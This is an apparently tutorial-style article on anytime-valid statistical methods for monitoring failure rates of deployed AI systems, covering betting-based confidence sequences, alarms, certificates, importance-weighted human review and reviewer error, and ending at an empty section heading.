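# Anytime-valid monitoring of AI failures when loss labels are scarce, delayed or costly

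## Why repeated checks on a live system need their own statistics

Anytime-valid monitoring is a family of statistical methods for tracking how often a running system fails, with error guarantees that hold however often someone inspects the results. It grew out of sequential analysis, the analysis of data while they are still arriving. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, recounts that Abraham Wald devised an early version for testing munitions and could publish it only after the Second World War. These methods now matter for AI because a deployed system produces far more outputs than people can check, and many of its failures show only when someone who knows the subject looks closely.

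Before the 2026 US midterm elections, for example, McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures from a test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. One chatbot gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Someone has to look up the real deadline to catch an error like this, because the answer itself gives no sign that it is wrong.

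Checking chatbot answers by hand takes a lot of work. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, of which 1,800 were replies to ordinary voter questions. The researchers first wrote complete reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors in the 1,800 replies, and seven analysts coded them by hand. The analysts judged 29% of the English replies incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. These results cover only one point in time, and the researchers warn that developers may change how their products handle election questions before the vote.

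A company or hospital that runs an AI system needs to keep measuring how often the system fails, but it often has no plan for doing so. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual and sporadic, and say the true labels are often late, costly or missing.

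### The running example

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. People can review 100 of them, and the operator tolerates a failure rate of 5%.

The *loss* of an output is a number from 0 to 1 that records how badly the output failed. It is often 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but someone has to decide how much each kind of flaw counts, and that decision changes the result. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete. If an incomplete answer has loss 0, the average loss is 12%; if it has loss 0.5, the average is 20%. A *label* is the human or expert judgment that reveals the loss of one output. The *risk* is the system's expected loss on the outputs it produces, which is the failure rate when losses are 0 or 1. The *review budget* is the average share of outputs that people may label,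 which is 1% here.

For now, we assume that the 100 conversations are a fair random sample, that the system does not change, and that every label arrives immediately. Sampling probabilities, covered later, determine how the reviewed conversations can represent the other 9,900.

### What daily looks do to a 95% interval

Suppose the true risk is 5% and reviewers find five failures among the first day's 100 labels. The ordinary 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) then runs from about 1% to 9%. The operator recomputes it the next day from 200 labels, then from 300, and so on. Each interval has roughly a 5% chance of missing the true risk, but the chance that at least one of them misses is higher. An operator who acts on the first striking result faces that higher chance of error.

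Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast this error grows in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). In their figures for normally distributed data, as reproduced by Ludbrook, a test at the 5% level has a 19% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once over 10 looks, 25% over 20, 32% over 50 and 37% over 100. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, extends the series to 53% for 1,000 looks and 100% for an unlimited number. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) obtained a similar result, 37.6% for 100 looks, from 20,000 simulated runs of an imaginary school trial.

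In the 1969 paper, yes-or-no data gave lower false-finding rates of 5.5% for 10 looks, 17.1% for 50 and 22.7% for 100. Most of the gap comes from the set-up, which Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes as a fair coin tested after every toss. The first five tests cannot reject anything, since even five heads in a row have a two-sided probability of 6.25%. An operator who adds 100 labels between looks does not get this protection and is closer to the case of normally distributed data, though the match is rough with only five or so failures a day. A month of daily looks should then produce a false finding between a quarter and a third of the time.

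Testing each day's batch on its own is worse. The batches are independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm after $t$ tests at level $\alpha$ is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, which is 79% for 30 daily tests at the 5% level. The formula appears in GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a software package for monitoring AI systems.

The error reaches 100% even though the average settles down to the truth, because the average's distance from the truth *measured in standard errors* keeps fluctuating. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of that distance grow without limit, at about $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ after $n$ observations. This growth is extremely slow, but the distance eventually passes 1.96, so anyone who keeps checking until it does will get a statistically significant result. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, give the old name for this practice, "sampling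 to a foregone conclusion".

Repeated checks can inflate the error rate even when the analyst takes ordinary precautions. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which studies experiments run by websites, considers an analyst who stops only when both the result is significant and a sample-size calculator, given the effect seen so far, indicates that there are enough data. By 10,000 observations, this analyst's error rate is more than twice the nominal rate.

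A well-tried solution in medicine is to use a stricter significance level for each look. Pocock calculates that a trial with 10 planned looks keeps its overall error rate at 5% if each test uses a level of 1.06%; with 20 looks, the level is 0.75%. But the investigators must fix the number of looks in advance. They can do that for a cancer trial, which has a planned end, but an AI assistant may run for years, and its operator will want to check the results after every complaint.

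### Confidence sequences and e-processes

The alternative is to ask for a guarantee that covers all looks from the start. Write $R$ for the risk and $C_t$ for the interval computed from the first $t$ labels. An ordinary interval satisfies

$$\text{for every } t:\quad P(R \in C_t) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

while a *confidence sequence* satisfies

$$P(\text{for every } t:\ R \in C_t) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the only change is that "for every $t$" has moved inside the probability. With $\alpha = 5\%$, there is a 95% chance that *every* interval contains the true value, so the operator can check the interval after each label and stop at any time for any reason, including that the latest interval looks good.

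These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones, but they can still be narrow enough to be useful. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences that are valid at every sample size and whose widths shrink to zero, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. One of its bounds grows at the rate of the law of the iterated logarithm, which is about the slowest rate possible for a bound that must always hold.

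The tool behind most of the methods that follow is the *e-process*, and the easiest way to understand it is as a bettor's money. Someone doubts a hypothesis and bets against it, starting with one unit. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable on average. In symbols, the wealth $M_t$ is never negative, starts at 1 and satisfies

$$E[M_t \mid \text{everything seen before step } t] \le M_{t-1}.$$

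Probabilists call such a process a non-negative supermartingale. An e-process is any non-negative process that stays at or below a wealth of this kind whenever the hypothesis is true. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use this definition and rely on a bound that Jean Ville proved in 1939:

$$P(\text{the e-process ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha .$$

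With $\alpha = 5\%$ the threshold is 20. To see why Ville's inequality holds, imagine 1,000 people who each bring one pound to a game whose odds are fair or worse. Each leaves as soon as they hold at least 20 pounds. No rule for when to leave can make such a game profitable on average, so at any deadline the players together hold at most 1,000 pounds on average. Everyone who has left holds at least 20 pounds, so on average at most 50 players, or 5%, can have left. This bound holds for any deadline, however late.

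### Betting on the failure rate

To show that the assistant is good enough, the operator bets against the hypothesis that it is not, i.e. that its risk is $\theta$ or more, where $\theta$ is the tolerated limit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, are the standard source for the wealth to use, which Xu and colleagues write for this hypothesis as

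$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i(\theta - L_i)\bigr),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th reviewed output and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet on it. An output with no loss multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda_i\theta$, a small gain. A complete failure multiplies it by $1-\lambda_i(1-\theta)$, which is a much bigger setback when $\theta$ is small.

The expected value of the $i$-th factor, given the past, is $1+\lambda_i(\theta-R)$. If $R \ge \theta$ and the bet is not negative, this is at most 1, so the wealth cannot grow on average and Ville's inequality applies. The bet must also not exceed $1/(1-\theta)$, or a failure could push the wealth below zero. Finally, the bet must be *predictable*, meaning that the bettor chooses it using only what was known before the current label. A bettor who saw the label first could bet only when there was no failure, and the wealth could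 then grow even when $R \ge \theta$.

When the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the operator may conclude that the risk is below $\theta$, a conclusion called a certificate. Betting in the other direction can raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues note that bets of this form account for all the admissible e-processes for the mean of a bounded quantity, so the operator loses nothing by using only these bets.

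The bets also yield a confidence sequence. A separate bettor plays against each possible value of $\theta$, and the confidence set at any moment contains the values whose bettor has not yet reached 20. The bettor playing against the true risk has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the true value always stays in the set with probability at least 95%. For these one-directional bets, the largest value remaining in the set is an upper bound on the risk.

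### The example with every label in hand

In the running example, the limit on the risk, $\theta$, and the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion, $\alpha$, are both 5%. The largest allowed bet is $1/0.95 \approx 1.053$. With this bet, each clean review multiplies the wealth by $1/0.95$, so the wealth passes 20 after 59 clean reviews in a row, well within the first day. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time gets through 59 reviews without a failure with probability $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, which is below $\alpha$, as the error guarantee requires.

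But if the operator bets everything, the first failure multiplies the wealth by zero, and no later success can restore it. Even if the system's true failure rate is 1%, a fifth of the allowed rate, the operator has a 45% chance of losing everything within the first 59 reviews.

Betting half the maximum makes a failure less damaging. Each clean review then adds 2.6% to the wealth, so the certificate requires 116 clean reviews and comes on the second day. Each failure halves the wealth, and recovering the loss takes about 27 more clean reviews.

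The best bet depends on the true failure rate, which is unknown. For losses of 0 and 1 and a true rate $p$ below $\theta$, the fixed bet that makes log wealth grow fastest is a fraction $(\theta-p)/\theta$ of the largest bet. The table compares it with the half bet. Except in the row for a flawless system, each entry is log 20 divided by the average growth of log wealth per review, and real runs will vary widely around these values.

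| True failure rate | Best bet, as a share of the largest | Reviews to a certificate, best bet | Reviews to a certificate, half bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 59 | 116 |
| 1% | 80% | about 120 | about 160 |
| 2.5% | 50% | about 375 | about 375 |
| 4% | 20% | about 2,660 | wealth shrinks on average |

In the last row, the system fails 4% of the time and so meets the limit, but showing this at 100 reviews a day takes nearly four weeks even with the ideal bet. The half bet will probably never show it, because the evidence from that bet tends to grow only if the true failure rate is below about 3.6%. A badly chosen bet can delay or prevent a certificate, but the probability of a false one is still at most 5%.

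An operator who doesn't know the true rate can split the starting capital among several bets and add up the results. GLIDE uses a continuous version of this. The sum is still a valid wealth because an average of unfavourable games is unfavourable. With four equal shares, the total reaches the twentyfold threshold if one share grows eightyfold. At a true rate of 2.5%, with the half bet among the four, this adds at most about 170 reviews in a typical run, or less than two days' work. Spreading the capital more widely takes more reviews, since part of it is always bet on failure rates far from the true one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* gives this as one reason why such mixtures rarely come near their threshold when the hypothesis is true.

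## Which risk is being bounded

So far we have treated the assistant's risk as fixed. In practice, it can change as the developer updates the model, users ask new kinds of questions, and correct answers go out of date. "The failure rate is below 5%" can then mean at least three different things, and a monitor that works for one may be slow or invalid for another.

### Three targets

A *fixed population risk* is the expected loss on outputs from a single, unchanging source. It is the $R$ in the earlier betting examples. A false alarm means concluding that $R$ is above the limit when it isn't. The mix of users may change as long as the expected loss of each reviewed output stays the same, because the bets rely only on that. If the expected loss changes, there is no longer a single $R$ to bound.

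To describe a changing risk, write $R_i$ for the expected loss of the $i$-th reviewed output, given everything seen before it. With a fair random sample, this is the failure rate among the conversations that could have come up for that review. The *running average* since launch is

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i .$$

An alarm about this target is false if the running average is at or below the limit when the alarm goes off. With a suitable bound, the guarantee holds no matter how the risk drifts.

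The last target is the *conditional risk in every round*, meaning each $R_i$ on its own. An alarm is then false only if no $R_i$ has ever exceeded the limit. The guarantee holds even if the users, topics or model change, as long as each $R_i$ stays within the limit. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) uses this target and explicitly counts safe changes in the inputs as acceptable.

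*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) calls a hypothesis about the average "weak" and a hypothesis about every round "strong". Its example is a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will reject the strong hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is better overall. Similarly, suppose the assistant launches on a Monday and fails 2% of the time from Monday to Saturday and 8% of the time on Sundays. Its average over a week is just under 3%. An alarm would be correct if it were about individual rounds but false if it were about the running average.

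The targets come apart most clearly after a sudden change. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time for 20 days, and then an update raises the rate to 20%. The conditional risk passes 5% immediately. After $k$ bad days, the running average is

$$\frac{20 \times 2\% + k \times 20\%}{20+k},$$

which is exactly 5% on the fourth bad day and passes the limit on the fifth. If the same update comes after 200 good days, the running average passes 5% only on the 41st bad day. By then 82,000 conversations have failed since the update. Every five good days in the record buy about one more bad day, and a monitor needs longer still, because it sees 100 labels a day and not the true average.

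The running average is a sensible target for someone who cares about total harm since launch, such as an insurer that pays for each failure, but a poor one for someone deciding whether to switch the assistant off today.

### Certificates and alarms

The earlier bets lead to a certificate, by rejecting the hypothesis that the risk is at least $\theta$. An alarm rejects the hypothesis that the risk is at most $\tau$, and needs a separate wealth that grows with failures:

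$$A_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(L_i-\tau)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < 1/\tau .$$

The absence of an alarm does not certify that the failure rate is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the assistant really fails 6% of the time. Even with the best fixed bet, the alarm's wealth takes about 3,000 reviews to reach 20 at its average rate of growth, which is a month at 100 reviews a day. During that month, the assistant fails 600 times a day without an alarm. A monitor that received no labels would also satisfy the false-alarm guarantee, because it would never raise an alarm.

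Certificates, by contrast, can go out of date. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, point out that a certificate holds indefinitely only if the distribution is static. If the risk can change, a certificate from the earlier betting method shows only that the risk was below $\theta$ in at least one round so far. An upper bound on the running average supports a stronger claim, but only about the past. After 200 good days and then 20 bad ones, the running average is 3.6%, so a certificate that the average since launch is below 5% would be true even while one conversation in five was failing.

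An operator who keeps updating the model therefore needs a new certificate for each version, and the chances of error add up. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated this for a system that looks up documents before it answers. When each of 100 refreshes was certified at the full 5% level, the probability of an alarm or a failed certificate was 99.2%. Dividing the 5% among the refreshes restored the guarantee.

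Dividing the 5% permitted error among versions moderately increases the number of reviews needed. For example, the $i$-th version could receive a share $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ of the 5%, since these shares add up to one. The tenth version then has a permitted error of only 0.03%, but the evidence required grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. At a true failure rate of 2.5%, the tenth certificate therefore takes about 1,010 reviews with the best bet, compared with 375 at the full 5% level.

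### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm for the running average. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, call this method supervised risk monitoring and extend it with synthetic labels. It compares the live system with its own performance before launch, in three steps:

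1. Before launch, the operator labels a sample and computes an upper bound $U_0$ on the baseline risk $R_0$. The probability that $U_0$ is too low is at most $\delta_0$.
2. After launch, the operator computes a lower bound $B_t$ on the running average and updates it as labels arrive. The probability that $B_t$ is *ever* too high is at most $\delta_1$.
3. The alarm goes off when $B_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in risk that the operator tolerates.

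Suppose the running average never exceeds $R_0+\varepsilon$. If both bounds held, an alarm would imply $\bar R_t \ge B_t > U_0+\varepsilon \ge R_0+\varepsilon$, a contradiction. So a false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, and its probability is at most $\delta_0+\delta_1$. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically give each bound half of the total error allowance. An operator with an absolute limit of 5% can skip the baseline, compare $B_t$ with 5% and assign the whole error allowance to the live bound.

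The choice of bound makes a large difference when failures are uncommon. Suppose 1,000 labelled conversations before launch contain 20 failures, and $\delta_0$ is 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how little such losses vary, gives an upper bound of 6.3%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 3.1%. With a tolerated increase of three percentage points, the live bound must pass 9.3% if the Hoeffding bound is used and 6.1% if the exact one is used. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful changes from fewer labels.

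The live bound has to allow for drift. The betting bound from the earlier examples does not, because a bettor who knew about bad Sundays could bet only on Sundays and grow rich while the running average stayed low. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a bound by Howard and colleagues. It starts from a prediction $\hat L_i$ of each loss, such as the average of the earlier losses, and adds up the squared errors, $V_t=\sum_{i\le t}(L_i-\hat L_i)^2$. For any fixed $\lambda$ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, the process

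$$\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}(L_i-R_i)-\psi(\lambda)V_t\Bigr),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda,$$

is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Since $\lambda$ is the same in every round, all rounds count equally and the risks enter only through their sum, which is $t$ times the running average. Averaging the process over many values of $\lambda$ gives a bound that is reasonably tight at many sample sizes.

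In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the share of one class in the data rose from 25% to 85%, by ten points after every 200 cases. The monitor consistently detected the resulting increase in the running average. Podkopaev and Ramdas also fed distorted images to networks trained on clean ones. For handwritten digits, with a tolerated increase of ten points in the error rate, only shifting the digit was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the distortions to the human eye. For small photographs, the monitor tracked how often a set of candidate labels omitted the correct label, and only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. It is therefore hard to tell from how a change looks whether it will hurt performance, which is a good reason to monitor the loss itself.

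### Violations in individual rounds

Timans and colleagues monitor the conditional risk in every round, using the alarm wealth $A_t$. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before, and the proof does not require the outputs to be independent.

This target changes as soon as the failure rate does, but the monitor may take longer to react. A monitor with a fixed bet that is ideal for detecting a 20% failure rate loses about as much log wealth per day at a 2% rate as it gains at 20%. After 200 days at 2%, it needs about 200 days at 20% just to recover its starting wealth, which is about five times as long as the running average takes to pass the limit.

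Timans and colleagues mostly avoid this problem with the bet

$$\lambda_i=\max\left\{0,\ \min\left\{\frac{m-\tau}{s^2+(m-\tau)^2},\ \frac{1}{2\tau}\right\}\right\},$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of earlier losses. The bet is zero whenever $m$ is at or below the limit, so good days cost very little. In the running example, if $m$ covers only the last 100 reviews, the alarm comes about a day after the update at average growth rates, whether 20 or 200 good days came before.

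 If $m$ covers everything since launch, the bettor stays out until the observed average passes 5%, and the delay of about 41 days returns.

The experiments used a limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%, with 50 trials for each set-up:

- An outlier detector had to separate ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers, whose share rose by five points every 200 steps.
- A classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images had to recognise land use in the following five years.
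- A model of a ship's gas turbine had to keep predicting its condition as the compressor wore out.

Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting wealth generally had the shortest delays. The plain running average had shorter delays still, but it raised false alarms. Timans and colleagues compared this average directly with the limit, without the lower bound that gives Podkopaev and Ramdas's method its guarantee, so the false alarms are not evidence against supervised risk monitoring.

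An alarm of this kind shows that the risk exceeded the limit in some round. It doesn't show which round, or whether the problem is still there, and an operator might want to know both.

### Alarms on every stream

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports a result that looks bad for anytime-valid monitoring. The experiments used three frozen forecasting models and five real data streams, including weather and road traffic, with a small adapter that corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. A monitor watched the adapter's errors and triggered a protective response whenever the monitor's wealth reached 20. On streams with no artificial corruption, it fired in 135 of 135 runs. If its assumption had held, it should have fired in at most about seven. On synthetic data that met the assumption, the same code fired in at most 1 of 60 runs.

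The assumption was *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Weather and traffic data are not exchangeable, and Han and Qu do not claim that their clean streams were stationary. The alarms are therefore not evidence against Ville's inequality, and we can learn little from them about monitors that test whether the risk is at most $\tau$. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already shown that tests of exchangeability can respond similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, and can miss a harmful change that is present from the start. *WATCH* is meant to make these monitors more useful by adapting to mild changes in the inputs, but it still tests for changes in the data rather than for a risk above a stated limit.

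*The Premise Is the Problem*, a follow-up (Han, Li et al., 2026), traces much of the trouble to overlapping labels. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive labels shared 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation that changed only this overlap, the number of runs with an alarm rose from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The frozen models' errors also set off the monitor, so the adapter was not needed to trigger it.

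Risk monitors can fail in the same way. Suppose an operator feeds the alarm a seven-day average failure rate every day, as if each average were a new loss. Six of the seven days are already known, so after an unlucky week the next average will predictably be above 5%, and a bettor can profit from this even if the true risk never exceeds 5%. To prevent this, the operator should use each label only once when updating the wealth.

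The response to an alarm can also do harm. In Han and Qu's weather stream, repeated alarms kept resetting the adapter, and at one event its error was 12 times that of an adapter with no monitor. With the other two forecasting models, errors grew so large that all six clean runs had to stop. These breakdowns depended on an unrealistic set-up in which the adapter saw all 96 future values at once. With realistic delays, no clean weather run broke down, but errors were still higher than without the monitor. An operator who plans to roll back a model automatically should test the rollback on false alarms too.

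### When reviewers are wrong

All these guarantees concern the losses that reviewers record. If reviewers miss a fifth of failures and record no false ones, the recorded failure rate is 80% of the real one. A certificate that the recorded rate is below 5% then shows only that the real rate is below $5\%/0.8 = 6.25\%$. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers will not correct for the failures they miss.

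Alarms would also come later. In the earlier case, the recorded rates would be 1.6% before the update and 16% after it. The recorded running average would pass 5% on the seventh bad day instead of the fifth, or on the 62nd instead of the 41st.

More generally, if reviewers catch a share $s$ of failures and wrongly fail a share $f$ of good outputs, the recorded rate is

$$q = sR + f(1-R).$$

Good outputs greatly outnumber bad ones, so even a small $f$ can raise the recorded failure rate a lot. If the real rate is 5% and reviewers miss a fifth of the bad outputs, wrongly failing about 1% of good outputs brings the recorded rate back up to about 5%. If the real rate is 0.5%, the same reviewers would record about 1.4%, nearly three times the real rate.

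An operator can estimate $s$ by mixing known failures into the review queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, a 97.5% lower confidence bound on $s$ is about 71%. To claim a real rate below 5%, the operator should certify a recorded rate below about 3.5%, with a permitted error probability of 2.5%, so that the two error probabilities add up to 5%. This correction works only if the planted failures are no easier to spot than the real ones and the reviewers stay equally careful throughout.

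## Reviewing a random sample with known probabilities

The certificates and alarms so far have relied on a fair random sample, but an operator with few reviewers will be tempted to send them the outputs that look worst. Suppose an automated judge, an inexpensive model that predicts the loss of every output, flags 10% of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations. If 30% of the 1,000 flagged conversations fail and 1% of the other 9,000 fail, the assistant fails 300 + 90 = 390 times a day, so its true risk is 3.9%.

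An operator who reviews only flagged conversations sees a failure rate of 30%, nearly eight times the true rate. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. If the chance of review depends on information that also predicts the label, the average of the reviewed labels is usually biased.

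The operator might try to correct for this by counting every unflagged conversation as safe, which gives 300/10,000, or 3.0%. This estimate leaves out 90 failures a day, and it will not rise if the judge starts to miss more of them. If an update raised the failure rate of unflagged conversations from 1% to 5%, the true risk would be 7.5%, but the operator would still calculate 3.0%.

### The review coin

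The remedy is to give every conversation a known chance of review. For each output $X$, the operator's software first computes a review probability $q(X)$, which may depend on the judge's flag or anything else known at that point. It then flips a coin that sends the output to a reviewer with that probability. Write $Z=1$ if the coin selects the output and $Z=0$ if not. *Importance weighting* replaces the loss $L$ by

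$$\frac{Z\,L}{q(X)},$$

which is zero for an unreviewed output. A failure that had a 1% chance of review counts as 100 failures, since on average 99 others like it went unreviewed.

The weighted loss has the right average. Once we fix the output and its loss, only the coin is random, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{Z L}{q(X)}\,\middle|\,X,L\right]=\frac{L}{q(X)}\,P(Z=1\mid X,L)=L,$$

$$\text{and therefore}\quad E\!\left[\frac{Z L}{q(X)}\right]=E[L]=R.$$

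The proof does not require the judge's flags to be any good. Poor flags can make the estimate noisier, but they cannot bias it.

In the example, the operator could split the 100 daily reviews equally between the two groups. A flagged conversation then has a 5% chance of review and a weight of 20, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.56% and a weight of 180. On average, reviewers find 15 flagged failures a day, which count as 300, and 0.5 unflagged failures, which count as 90. The total is 390, which matches the true number of failures. But on about 60% of days, reviewers find no unflagged failures and the estimated failure rate is around 3.0%. Each unflagged failure they find adds 1.8 percentage points.

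This weighting comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952 for estimating a population total when some members are more likely to be sampled than others. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) also credits Narain, who published a year earlier. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* proves the result in much the same way as above, by writing the estimate as a sum over the whole population with a yes-or-no variable for each member. Machine learning uses the same random selection to choose which examples to label while a model is being trained. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses this set-up.

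### Betting with weighted losses

To get a guarantee that holds at all times, Xu and colleagues put the weighted loss into the earlier betting wealth:

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda_i\left(\theta-\frac{Z_i L_i}{q_i(X_i)}\right)\right).$$

The index $i$ now counts all outputs, including those that nobody reviews. The review rule $q_i$ also has an index because it may change in response to past data. For instance, an operator who finds several failures among medical questions may raise the review probability for such questions from 0.5% to 5%. Failures found before the change keep their weight of 200, and later ones get a weight of 20.

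The proof that this works is the earlier one with a condition added. Given everything seen before output $i$, the rule $q_i$ is a fixed function, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{Z_iL_i}{q_i(X_i)}\,\middle|\,\text{past}\right]
=E\!\left[\frac{L_i}{q_i(X_i)}\,P(Z_i=1\mid X_i,L_i,\text{past})\,\middle|\,\text{past}\right]
=E[L_i\mid\text{past}]=R_i .$$

The $i$-th factor therefore has conditional mean $1+\lambda_i(\theta-R_i)$, as it would with full labels. If the risk is at least $\theta$ in every round and the wealth stays non-negative, the rest of the earlier proof applies.

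The bet must not depend on the current output, although the review probability may. Suppose 10% of conversations are flagged, and 60% of flagged conversations and 1% of unflagged ones fail, so the true risk is 6.9%. A bettor who saw the flag first could bet only on unflagged conversations. The bettor's wealth would then grow, giving false evidence against the true hypothesis that the risk is at least 5%.

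Xu and colleagues take their proof from work on off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well another would have performed. Here the data come from a rule that selects a few outputs for review, and the operator wants to know what reviewing every output would have found. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) combined importance weights with betting for data collected under a fixed rule. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to rules that change with past data, and showed that the data need not be independent if the expected reward under the rule being evaluated stays constant.

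### Why small review probabilities force small bets

The bettor must choose $\lambda_i$ before knowing which output will come, so the bet has to allow for the worst case. This is a complete failure with the smallest review probability, which we write as $q$. The factor is then $1+\lambda(\theta-1/q)$, and it stays non-negative only if

$$\lambda\le\frac{1}{1/q-\theta}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the earlier limit of $1/(1-\theta)$. When $q$ is small, the limit is close to $q$ itself.

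For a uniform review probability of 1% and a tolerated risk of 5%, the largest bet is $1/99.95$, or about 0.01. Every conversation without a recorded failure then multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-\theta q)$, which is about 1.0005. If reviewers find no failure, the wealth reaches 20 after

$$\frac{\log 20}{-\log(1-0.0005)}\approx 5{,}990$$

conversations. This takes a little over 14 hours, and reviewers check about 60 conversations in that time. With every label in hand, the same certificate took 59 clean reviews, so leaving 99% of conversations unreviewed adds almost nothing to the number of labels needed.

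This holds only if the review probability is uniform. With the equal split between flagged and unflagged conversations, the smallest probability is 0.56%, and certifying a flawless system takes about 10,780 conversations and 108 reviews. If the operator cuts the review probability of unflagged conversations to 0.1% and uses the other 91 daily reviews on flagged ones, certification takes about 600 reviews over six days. The number of daily reviews is the same and reviewers still find no failures, but every bet must stay tiny because a conversation can now have a weight of 1,000.

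*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes the same effect in tests of whether an update has improved a model. If the judge is nearly certain about a prompt, a rule designed to minimise variance will rarely send it for labelling. An unexpected label on such a prompt would count heavily against the bettor, so bets must stay small even if no such label ever occurs.

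The cap does less harm when the system sometimes fails, because the best bet is then smaller. At the true risk of 3.9%, the best fixed bet under the equal split is about half the cap. At its average growth rate, this bet reaches a certificate in about 16 days, compared with 23 days under uniform review. An uneven rule can therefore be worse than uniform review for a flawless system but better for a mediocre one.

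Alarms have no such cap. Their wealth multiplies factors of the form $1+\lambda(ZL/q-\tau)$, which are lowest when the weighted loss is zero, so any bet below $1/\tau$ is safe whatever the weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use this fact to avoid the cap for upper bounds too. They point out that the largest weight can be a poor guide to the typical one, as in a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Their solution is to weight successes instead of failures. In the present notation, the factor becomes

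$$1+\lambda\left(\frac{Z(1-L)}{q}-(1-\theta)\right),$$

and any bet below $1/(1-\theta)$ is safe.

But this would be a bad trade-off for the assistant. Even with the best fixed bet, certifying a flawless system under uniform 1% review would take about 23 days instead of 14 hours. The bettor now needs to show that weighted successes add up to more than 95% of all conversations. Because conversations are selected at random, the number of reviews varies by about 10% from day to day, so it takes weeks to establish a difference of 5%.

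Karampatziakis and colleagues reduce this kind of noise by adding a second bet. The weights $Z/q$ average 1 by design, so a bet on their deviation from 1 is always fair. With one choice of the two bets, the factor is

$$1+\lambda\,\frac{Z}{q(X)}(\theta-L).$$

An unreviewed conversation now leaves the wealth unchanged. Under uniform review with the largest allowed bet, the certificate again takes exactly 59 clean reviews, no matter how many conversations go unreviewed.

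If the coin flip does not depend on the current output, the operator can drop the division by $q$, as *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* does for alarms. With an uneven rule, dropping the division would cause false alarms. Under the equal split, reviewers find failures in 15.5% of the conversations they check, so an unweighted monitor would soon raise an alarm about a system with a risk of 3.9%.

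### When the recorded probability is wrong

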